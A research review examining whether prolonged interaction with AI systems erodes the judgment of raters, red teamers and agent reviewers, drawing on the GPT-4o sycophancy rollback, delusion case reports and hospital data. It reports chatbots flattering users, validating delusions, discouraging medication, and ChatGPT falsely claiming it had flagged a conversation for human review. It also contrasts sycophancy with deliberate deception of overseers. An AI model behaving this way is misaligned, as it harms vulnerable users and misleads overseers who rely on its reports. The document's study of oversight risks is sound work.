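# How long interaction with AI systems can erode the judgment of their overseers

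## What do people who oversee AI do, and how could long exposure impair them?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. An overseer is anyone whose job is to test, rate, review, approve or make decisions about a system's behaviour. Lawmakers and companies both rely heavily on overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

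This arrangement works only if the overseer's judgment stays at least partly independent of the system, and it may not always do so. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) collects press reports of chatbot users whose delusions (fixed false beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence) seemed to grow out of long conversations. Two of its authors, both psychiatrists, describe similar patterns among their own patients in Britain. The people in these reports were users, not overseers, but overseers talk to the same kind of system, some of them for whole working days. Mitchell and her co-authors go further, arguing in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", though much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

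### Four kinds of overseer

Raters score AI answers, and developers use the scores for training. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an AlgorithmWatch investigation based on more than 50 in-depth interviews, describes a man in Brighton who worked from home for $15 an hour, asking a model questions and rating its replies for correctness, conciseness and suitability. Another worker, in India, compared two models' answers to the same prompt. A timer records the hours, and on some projects workers earn nothing for a task that exceeds its time limit. Exposure varies widely. The Brighton rater did about 36 hours of paid work in three months, while the nine people who checked machine-generated dialogues for *DyadMem* (2026), a test of AI memory, worked eight hours a day, five days a week, for two months, or nearly 350 hours each. Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000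 contracted AI workers, according to one estimate in The Nation (2025).

Testers, often called red teamers, try to make a model misbehave before the public can. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to this work in China. One tester described a day that begins with reading about new models and threats. The team then meets to plan tests, sets up an environment, simulates attacks and watches the responses, and the tester ends by writing a report for other departments. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes testers who play a malicious character in conversation with the model, draw out harmful text, document it and start again. Some report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, although they know they are talking to a machine.

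A reviewer approves or refuses the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. Most of what is known concerns software developers. While the agent works, it requests their permission to run a command, change a file or fetch data from outside. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. Their answers depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent, so long exposure could affect what they approve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that 17 experienced developers also set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, and read the code afterwards. Some took a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct.

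A manager who decides whether to release a model may hardly talk to it, but can still misjudge it because the favourable numbers come from people the model has already pleased. In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, but a few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

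The episode is also some evidence against the worry that long exposure erodes judgment. OpenAI's expert testers spend a lot of time with each new model, and their assessments were more accurate than the metrics, though none of them identified the problem as flattery. But their kind of judgment is fragile. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, notes in its discussion of the same release that people who judge a model by feel can easily argue themselves into either verdict.

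### How ratings train a model, and why flattery can result

The rater's position is special because the rater's judgment ends up inside the system. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first train a model on good examples of prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers use the choices to train a preference model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula is

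P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the last stage developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the person it talks to at the expense of accuracy. The method can produce it unintentionally. Suppose that, when two answers are equally accurate, raters pick the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The preference model will then learn to score agreement about 0.2 points higher, and the last stage of training will reward agreement in every conversation. In real data, raters do appear to favour agreement. Hiring more raters does not help if most of them lean the same way. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk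 point out, averaging removes random errors but can leave a persistent shift in one direction. Dohnány and colleagues call the general problem proxy failure, in which a system that maximises a stand-in for what people value, such as a thumbs-up, can drift away from what they actually value.

Human ratings are one of several influences on a modern model. OpenAI says the signals it uses include correctness, safety and conformity with its written specification. It also says that in the GPT-4o update, a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

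### Four ways in which exposure could do harm

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Gausen adds that influence accumulates with repeated exposure. The possible harms to an overseer are changed beliefs, emotional attachment, less careful checking, and loss of the skill needed to check. It is useful to separate these harms because they call for different evidence and probably different remedies.

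An AI system could change its overseers' beliefs through persuasion, meaning communication that changes what a person believes or does, whether or not the speaker has a goal. An overseer might adopt the system's view of some outside question, or come to believe without good grounds that the system is safe, wise or conscious. Delusion is the extreme case. To show the effect, a researcher would have to record overseers' beliefs before the assignment and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with the beliefs of similar staff on other work. Even then, something other than persuasion could have caused the change. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that prolonged exposure to disturbing material can alter the personal beliefs of people who work with it, which could happen without the system persuading them of anything.

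An overseer can become emotionally attached to an AI system without changing any of their factual beliefs about it. If they treat the system as a companion, they have something to lose by judging it unfavourably. Private use after hours, or distress when a company retires the model, would be signs of attachment but would not show that it harms oversight. Evidence of harm would be the overseer scoring a favourite model's answers higher than the same answers with the model's name removed.

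Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and tiredness can each make overseers check less carefully, even if the AI has not persuaded them of anything or won their affection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. Evidence of this decline is comparatively easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review time drops while approvals hold steady and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them.

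Loss of skill is easily mistaken for inattention, because both let errors through. Having a reviewer examine a piece of work without AI help, with quiet time and a good reason to concentrate, distinguishes the two. If the reviewer finds the errors, they had the skill but had not been paying attention. If they perform worse than they once did, their skill has decayed, and rest will not restore it.

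One can guess how the risks differ by role. Long role-play with a model could change a tester's beliefs or create attachment. A reviewer who clicks through requests all day is more exposed to inattention and, if the agent now does work the reviewer used to do, to loss of skill. Raters move from task to task and may have less chance to become attached to any one model, but their lapses can affect more people, because training can pass them on to everyone who uses the system.

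### When growing trust is no erosion

An overseer can have good reason to trust a system more over time. Systems do improve, and a person who checks a system's work for a year and finds it sound ought to trust it more. Trust is a sign of eroded judgment when it grows without the overseer examining evidence that the system is reliable, or when it persists despite evidence that the system is unreliable.

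It is hard to tell from approval records whether an agent has improved or its reviewer has started missing more errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 actions, and a reviewer catches 80 of them. A year later, the same reviewer rejects only 20 actions in 1,000. The agent may now make 25 errors, of which the reviewer still catches four in five, or it may still make 100, of which the reviewer catches only one in five. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a falling rate of disagreement can indicate growing acquiescence, but the rate alone is equally consistent with both explanations. It is stronger evidence of acquiescence if disagreement falls while the tasks get harder. Planted errors provide better evidence still, because the investigator knows how many there are.

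Planted errors are not a conclusive test of a reviewer's judgment either. Attention is limited, so it can be sensible to check a reliable system less, and a reviewer who does so will miss more planted errors even with their judgment intact. The better test is whether they check closely again when there is cause to, for example after an update or before an irreversible action. Trust in one version is weak evidence about the next, and a system can change without changing its name, as GPT-4o did in five major updates over about a year. A long record of approvals may feel reassuring, but it is no evidence of reliability if nobody examined what was approved.

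### Flattery as a by-product, and deception with a purpose

None of the effects described so far require an AI system to want anything. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o flattered people because the balance of training signals had shifted. Training on reviewers' approvals could go further, also without any intent by the system. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that if tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries with little scrutiny, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour more such summaries.

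A system that pursues a goal is a different case from a sycophantic one. Gausen uses the word deception only for a model's capability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically. The effect on a given overseer might be identical, but the pattern across overseers should differ. Sycophancy pushes people towards what they already think, so two overseers with opposite views would drift further apart, and their disagreement would reveal the problem. A system that tried to win over its supervisors would push them all in the same direction, so their agreement would not show that their judgment was sound. The contrast is imperfect, since flattery can also leave everyone with too high an opinion of the system itself.

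### Why most of the evidence comes from other people

Hardly any studies have followed actual overseers over time. One exception, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed anything. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one reported a growing sense of mastery. But the study examined how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they got better or worse at spotting faults. The required workload was also small, with a minimum of five conversations a week.

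Secrecy explains part of the gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews because companies do much of their testing in confidential settings that field researchers can rarely enter, and the raters in AlgorithmWatch's investigation had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Turnover may be another obstacle, since more than half of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, existing rating datasets usually omit what a rater had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences among its open questions.

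The case for erosion therefore has to rely on evidence from other groups, each of which resembles overseers only in some ways. Ordinary chatbot users talk to the same systems, but they choose their own subjects and often want comfort, whereas an overseer's job is to find fault. Cult members and patients who adopt a relative's delusion live under one influence for years, but that influence is human, and they don't get a break from it each evening as overseers do. Professional inspectors have the most similar job, but most of them inspect things that cannot talk to them, though financial auditors deal with clients who have good reason to be agreeable.

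## What happens in conversations that end in delusion?

An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that arose or grew during sustained use of a chatbot, whatever else contributed to it. The published cases mostly concern ordinary users, and they are more extreme than anything an overseer is likely to go through. But the people involved often kept their transcripts, which show what they asked, what the chatbot answered, and how their attempts to check a false belief failed.

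### A woman searching for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania. She understood language models well and had worked with them in school and in her job, though not with chatbots.

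She began using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her requests were routine. Others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he might have left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night with the chatbot, gave it more details about him, and urged it to "unlock" information using "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote that she was not crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock again "in the right rhythm". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and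 that she could communicate with her brother.

Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and had it act as a therapist. By then her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took the same antipsychotic and recovered within three days.

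Nobody can say whether the chatbot caused the woman's relapse. Her delusion returned when she resumed using it, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep. Her history is compatible with all three possibilities that Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, describes in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom of psychosis, much as one of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could hasten or worsen an illness in someone already predisposed to it.

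A second clinical report is also hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and who slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, which he then refused. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

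His account after recovering is more relevant to overseers than the illness itself. He explained that after several years of using AI reliably at home and at work, he had come to see it as a source he could trust. Both patients became ill within days, too fast to count as slow erosion, but his trust took years to build. An overseer could develop the same trust through ordinary, successful work. The woman's case is also a reason not to assume that technical knowledge protects people, although she was badly short of sleep and most overseers will not share her other risk factors.

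### How Allan Brooks tried to check his discovery

Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, had no known history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI quotes many of his exchanges with ChatGPT. His lawyers chose the excerpts, and their claims about OpenAI's motives are allegations. Still, the quoted messages show in unusual detail how a person can keep asking whether something is true and never get an independent answer.

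Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and similar tasks. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to mathematics and physics, and when he remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. They developed a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested it might reframe some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics. Later it told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications.

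According to the complaint, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy". When he wanted proof, it ran simulations and reported that they had worked. He also asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It said no and cited the programs he had been debugging, the encryption keys he had supposedly cracked and the late nights he had put in. It added that his code would still perform in the real world.

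Each of these checks depended on the system whose claims were in doubt, including the running code, which may have seemed like an exception. A program can run without errors even if the theory behind it is wrong. The developers who assumed code was correct because it passed a test made a milder version of this mistake.

Brooks did hear from one outsider. On 19 May he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother had not been there for the whole process, and listed reasons why Brooks was not delusional, including that he had asked for peer review and expert opinion. But no expert had given an opinion. Asking for a review can feel almost as reassuring as passing one, which is a risk in any organisation that records whether a check took place but not what it found.

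With ChatGPT's help he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies to warn them about the threat to encryption. When they did not answer, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". The silence may have both made him more paranoid, according to the complaint, and given him his first doubts, as Michigan Public (2026) reports.

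Finally Brooks described the discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This ended his belief in them, which 50 questions to the first chatbot had not done. Gemini was a different model and had taken no part in the weeks of conversation that produced the theory, and the case cannot show which of these mattered more. The man in Shah and Morrin's report also gave a different model a prompt he had used with ChatGPT, and it suggested that he see a doctor. A second chatbot will not always give such sensible answers.

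When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the theory and then, after a long exchange, wrote that it had reinforced a narrative and failed to break a feedback loop. By then Brooks believed the theory was false, so ChatGPT was agreeing with him by confessing, and its confession is not a reliable account of what had gone wrong. ChatGPT then told him falsely that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI.

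That last claim briefly unsettled Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher with the background of an overseer, who later read the whole conversation of more than a million words. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler knew from four years at the company that ChatGPT could not report itself. Yet its assurances were so adamant that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which told him it had not. Adler doubted only one technical fact, which is far from delusion, but he did so while reading a transcript written for someone else, much of which he already knew was false.

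Adler also ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, on one of the conversations. They marked 83% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages as over-validating Brooks and 86% as showing unwavering agreement. So OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but Adler told Nolan that nothing connected them to the rest of the safety system. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and got mostly generic replies. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

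### Patterns in the logs of 19 users

It is hard to tell from individual cases which features are typical, so *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines logs collected from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It focuses on delusional spirals, conversations in which a person's confidence in a false belief rises as the person and chatbot respond to each other. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the model is known, it was usually GPT-4o. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, and nine had discussed whether AI was sentient. One started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

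To measure what the messages contained, the researchers read logs together and drew up 53 codes, each describing one kind of message with examples. They tested the codes in three rounds of labelling and kept 28. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

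To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing its answers. Three people judged each message. Agreement was moderate to good. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 among the humans and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. The model's errors were mostly false positives. The humans rejected 116 of the 299 messages it flagged, while it missed only eight of the 191 they counted as matches. The study's rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

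Averaged across participants, 65% of chatbot messages affirmed or encouraged the user, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. The sentience figure is more reliable than the one for grand significance. Human reviewers confirmed 13 of the 14 messages flagged for sentience but only four of the 13 flagged for grand significance, and they hardly agreed with one another on the latter category. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate of grand significance would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a firm estimate.

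Moore and colleagues also combine several codes into an overall rate of sycophancy, which their introduction puts at more than 80% of chatbot messages but their results put at more than 70%. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, uses the lower figure. That seems the better choice, because the results weight each participant equally, and one participant supplied almost a third of all the messages.

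But even a rate of 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. One of the sycophancy codes covers restating what the user has said, which a helpful assistant might do in any conversation. The researchers did not apply the codes to the logs of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If those logs showed as much sycophancy, it could still be part of the cause, but it would not explain why only some users became deluded. The participants were also selected for harm. They came forward because they or their families believed a chatbot had hurt them, many belonged to the same support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Brooks helped the researchers contact participants, so the study is not fully independent of the publicised cases.

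The paper's most interesting result concerns the length of conversations. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error.

The quantity e^β₁ is the estimated ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message with the code to the number remaining after one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was more than 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, so a conversation that would normally have 50 messages left would have more than 100. The ratio was more than 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it in return and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

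This could mean that romance and claims of sentience keep people talking, or that people already absorbed in a conversation are more inclined to bring them up. Certain users may also simply have longer and more romantic conversations. Among participants with more than one conversation, median length ranged from 6 messages to 196, and the equation has no term for differences between people. The researchers allowed for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated their margins of error, but this does not rule out the last explanation. They present the result as a correlation and call for studies that could establish cause.

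Researchers might learn much more about slow erosion from these logs, eleven of which span between 346 and 1,006 days. Moore and colleagues counted types of message and followed sequences within conversations, but did not trace how each user's judgment changed from month to month. A later study could use the same logs to check whether users asked for evidence less often or accepted weaker answers before any delusion appeared, since those changes would matter most in an overseer.

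### The amplification spiral

Augustin and his co-authors suggest that three features of chatbots work together in these cases. The first is linguistic alignment, in which a chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. The second, which they call hyperpersonalised generation, is the production of new content from the user's own ideas and history. The third is sycophancy, which here means validating a belief without testing it. They call the combination an amplification spiral, a phrase they take from people who have experienced it.

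The three features can occur separately. A chatbot can copy someone's style while disagreeing with them, or flatter everyone in the same stock phrases. All three seem to be present in the case of the woman searching for her brother. When she asked the chatbot to unlock something, it replied with an image of a door. It also listed her brother's traces online and told her she was not crazy.

Each feature is supported by independent evidence, though the quality of that evidence varies. For mirrored language, Augustin and colleagues cite a study in which 16 language models adapted to the length and style of their partners' messages. In another study, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved gradually towards the model's way of speaking. Overseers' language might well shift gradually too, but that would not show that they had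 adopted the system's beliefs.

The evidence on personalised content comes largely from case reports and the press. In their logs, Moore and colleagues also often noticed the chatbot rephrasing a user's idea, extending it, and then telling the user that it was unique and had grand implications. Augustin and his co-authors argue that this goes beyond agreement, because the chatbot supplies new material for the person to believe. Brooks's theory fits this description, since ChatGPT provided the theory's name, its supposed applications and the simulations that seemed to confirm it.

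Sycophancy has the strongest support of the three and may be the most important. The review cites preliminary evidence that sycophancy makes people more certain of their beliefs, and separate work suggesting that chatbots become more sycophantic when users express more certainty. Together, these effects would reinforce each other. Simulated conversations also suggest that sycophancy plays a causal role, and a later section examines a formal model of such a feedback loop.

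Augustin and his co-authors acknowledge that it is still a hypothesis that the three features combine to produce delusions in real people, and that no reported case has established that using a chatbot caused a delusion. It is also unclear whether all three features are needed. Sycophancy might cause most of the harm and mirrored language very little. An experiment could test this by giving people versions of one chatbot, each with a single feature removed, and measuring how their confidence in some harmless false claim changed over several weeks.

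The hypothesis also does not explain why most heavy users never become deluded. Augustin and colleagues distinguish people whose existing illness a chatbot worsens from previously healthy people who develop new false beliefs. For the healthy group, they consider conspiracy beliefs and the influence of cults better comparisons than schizophrenia. Overseers with no psychiatric illness would fall into this group, for which there is less evidence. Brooks is the clearest example.

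Overseers would also encounter the three features to different degrees. A rater who compares unrelated pairs of answers may see plenty of flattery, but little of it draws on the rater's own life or ideas. A tester who spends days in a single role-play, or a developer who works for months with an agent that remembers earlier sessions, could encounter all three. Their total hours may even be similar to those of Brooks, who spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days. The checkers of machine-generated dialogues described earlier worked about as long, but they spread the hours over two months and read conversations rather than taking part in them.

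## How common are these delusions, and who is at risk?

Transcripts cannot show how often chatbot users become deluded, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Researchers at two hospital systems, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark, have searched patients' records for cases. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis (a loss of touch with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations) or mania. The two searches and OpenAI's estimate all gave figures far below 1%, but they count different things, and none measures the risk to a healthy person who works with AI all day.

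### What hospital records show

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to discard chance matches. This left 73 patients. Seventeen had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, which the researchers called AI psychosis. These 28 patients were 0.013% of everyone in the search, or about one in 7,700.

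Of these 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 harmless users and eight of the 28 who had delusions about AI without recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that this is because early psychosis is confusing and people going through it are "hungry for answers". The groups are small, but harmless use did not turn up more often in first episodes. This suggests that the difference isn't just due to clinicians asking new patients more questions and so hearing more about chatbots.

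People having a first episode of psychosis may already have had other mental illnesses. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Only 11 of the 28 were not first-episode patients, so at least 14 of the 17 who were must have had a history of medication, and at least five must have had an earlier hospital stay. Some may have started medication during the episode itself, but few of these patients can have resembled an overseer in good mental health.

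Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this timing fits the model's reputation for sycophancy, but that their study design cannot show causation. More than half of the study period also fell after the release, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were probably growing. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 records.

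The Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, covered nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched the patients' notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found matches in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The study also found, though this received less attention, that 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

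Both studies probably missed many cases, since they could find only what a clinician had written down. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the Danish group, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in recorded cases to growing awareness among staff, so the trend in recorded cases is not a reliable measure of the trend in illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, says that even patients who mention a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. A clinician could then record the delusion and the chatbot use without learning that the two were connected.

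### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues multiply the first percentage by more than 800 million weekly users and get roughly half a million people. That figure includes everyone with possible signs, whatever the cause, so it is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT made ill.

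An automated system flags the conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that 250 users in every million are psychotic or manic and that the system detects 80% of them, or 200 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, that adds about 500 people. The total would be about 700 in a million, which matches OpenAI's 0.07%, but most of the people flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate and warned that the number might change materially as its methods improved.

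The system could also miss people with delusions. Under OpenAI's guidelines, an isolated delusion is a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, so someone with a single false belief and an otherwise orderly life might not count towards the 0.07%. Allan Brooks wrote to ChatGPT mostly about mathematics, and much of what he wrote might not have looked like an emergency.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

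One of the two estimates (0.07%) is more than five times the other (0.013%), although Bergson and colleagues write that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's. Even identical numbers would mean little, because the estimates describe different groups over different periods.

| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 215,712 people in mental health care | 53,974 people in psychiatric care | ChatGPT users active in a given week |
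| Period | about 40 months | about 33 months | one week |
| What counts as a case | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Any psychiatric harm that chatbot use may have contributed to | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Method | Researchers read clinical notes | Researchers read clinical notes | Automated system flags conversations |
| Result | 0.013% | 0.07% (0.02% for delusions) | 0.07% |

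The Danish figure of 0.07% happens to match OpenAI's, but the match is misleading because the Danish figure includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and describes people who were already in psychiatric care.

OpenAI's figure of about 0.07% covers a single week. If the same users showed signs every week, the figure for a whole year would also be about 0.07%, but if different users did so each week, it would be more than 3%. OpenAI's weekly estimate is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. The Vanderbilt percentage is a share of all mental health patients, although only those with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

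The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Some people become psychotic every week for reasons unrelated to AI, and many of them now use chatbots. If, for example, 0.1% of adults were psychotic or manic in any given week before chatbots existed, OpenAI's 0.07% would be lower than expected and no sign of harm. Overlap between psychosis and chatbot use is especially likely among young adults. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at about that age. To measure the risk from chatbots, a study would have to compare how many heavy users and similar non-users become psychotic. None of these three sources does so.

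### Four roles a chatbot can play

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, has proposed a typology with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient representative Spencer Roux. It sorts cases by what the chatbot contributed, and Torous explains it in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. It is an amplifier if it makes an existing illness worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a chatbot romance keeps them awake and away from other people. A chatbot is a co-author if it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges and encourages risky action. Torous's example is the young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that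 he was an assassin. A chatbot can also be the object of a delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away from that person would probably not stop the illness.

Bergson and colleagues applied the typology to their 28 cases. They classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted no category.

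It is surprising that no chatbot was classed as a co-author, because chatbots clearly helped build the delusions in the transcripts that researchers and lawyers have examined. The most likely explanation is that clinical notes seldom record conversations in enough detail to show who contributed what. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the person's medical history, co-author on what the chatbot wrote, and object on what the delusion is about, so one case can fit several categories, and assigning one role to each patient hides this. For example, ChatGPT could count as catalyst, co-author and object for the woman who searched for her dead brother.

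The low number of catalysts is also uncertain. To call a chatbot a catalyst, a rater has to judge from the notes that the patient was well before using it, which is difficult because early psychosis often goes unnoticed for some time. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83% of cases, and a third researcher settled the rest. With only three catalysts, a few different decisions could have doubled the number or reduced it to nearly zero.

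### Is heavy use a symptom or a cause?

Torous expected a wave of patients when the press began reporting on AI psychosis, but his clinic did not see one. He considers catalyst cases very rare, and points out that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. But the Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News. Both observations can be true, since AI can feature in many delusions it did not start.

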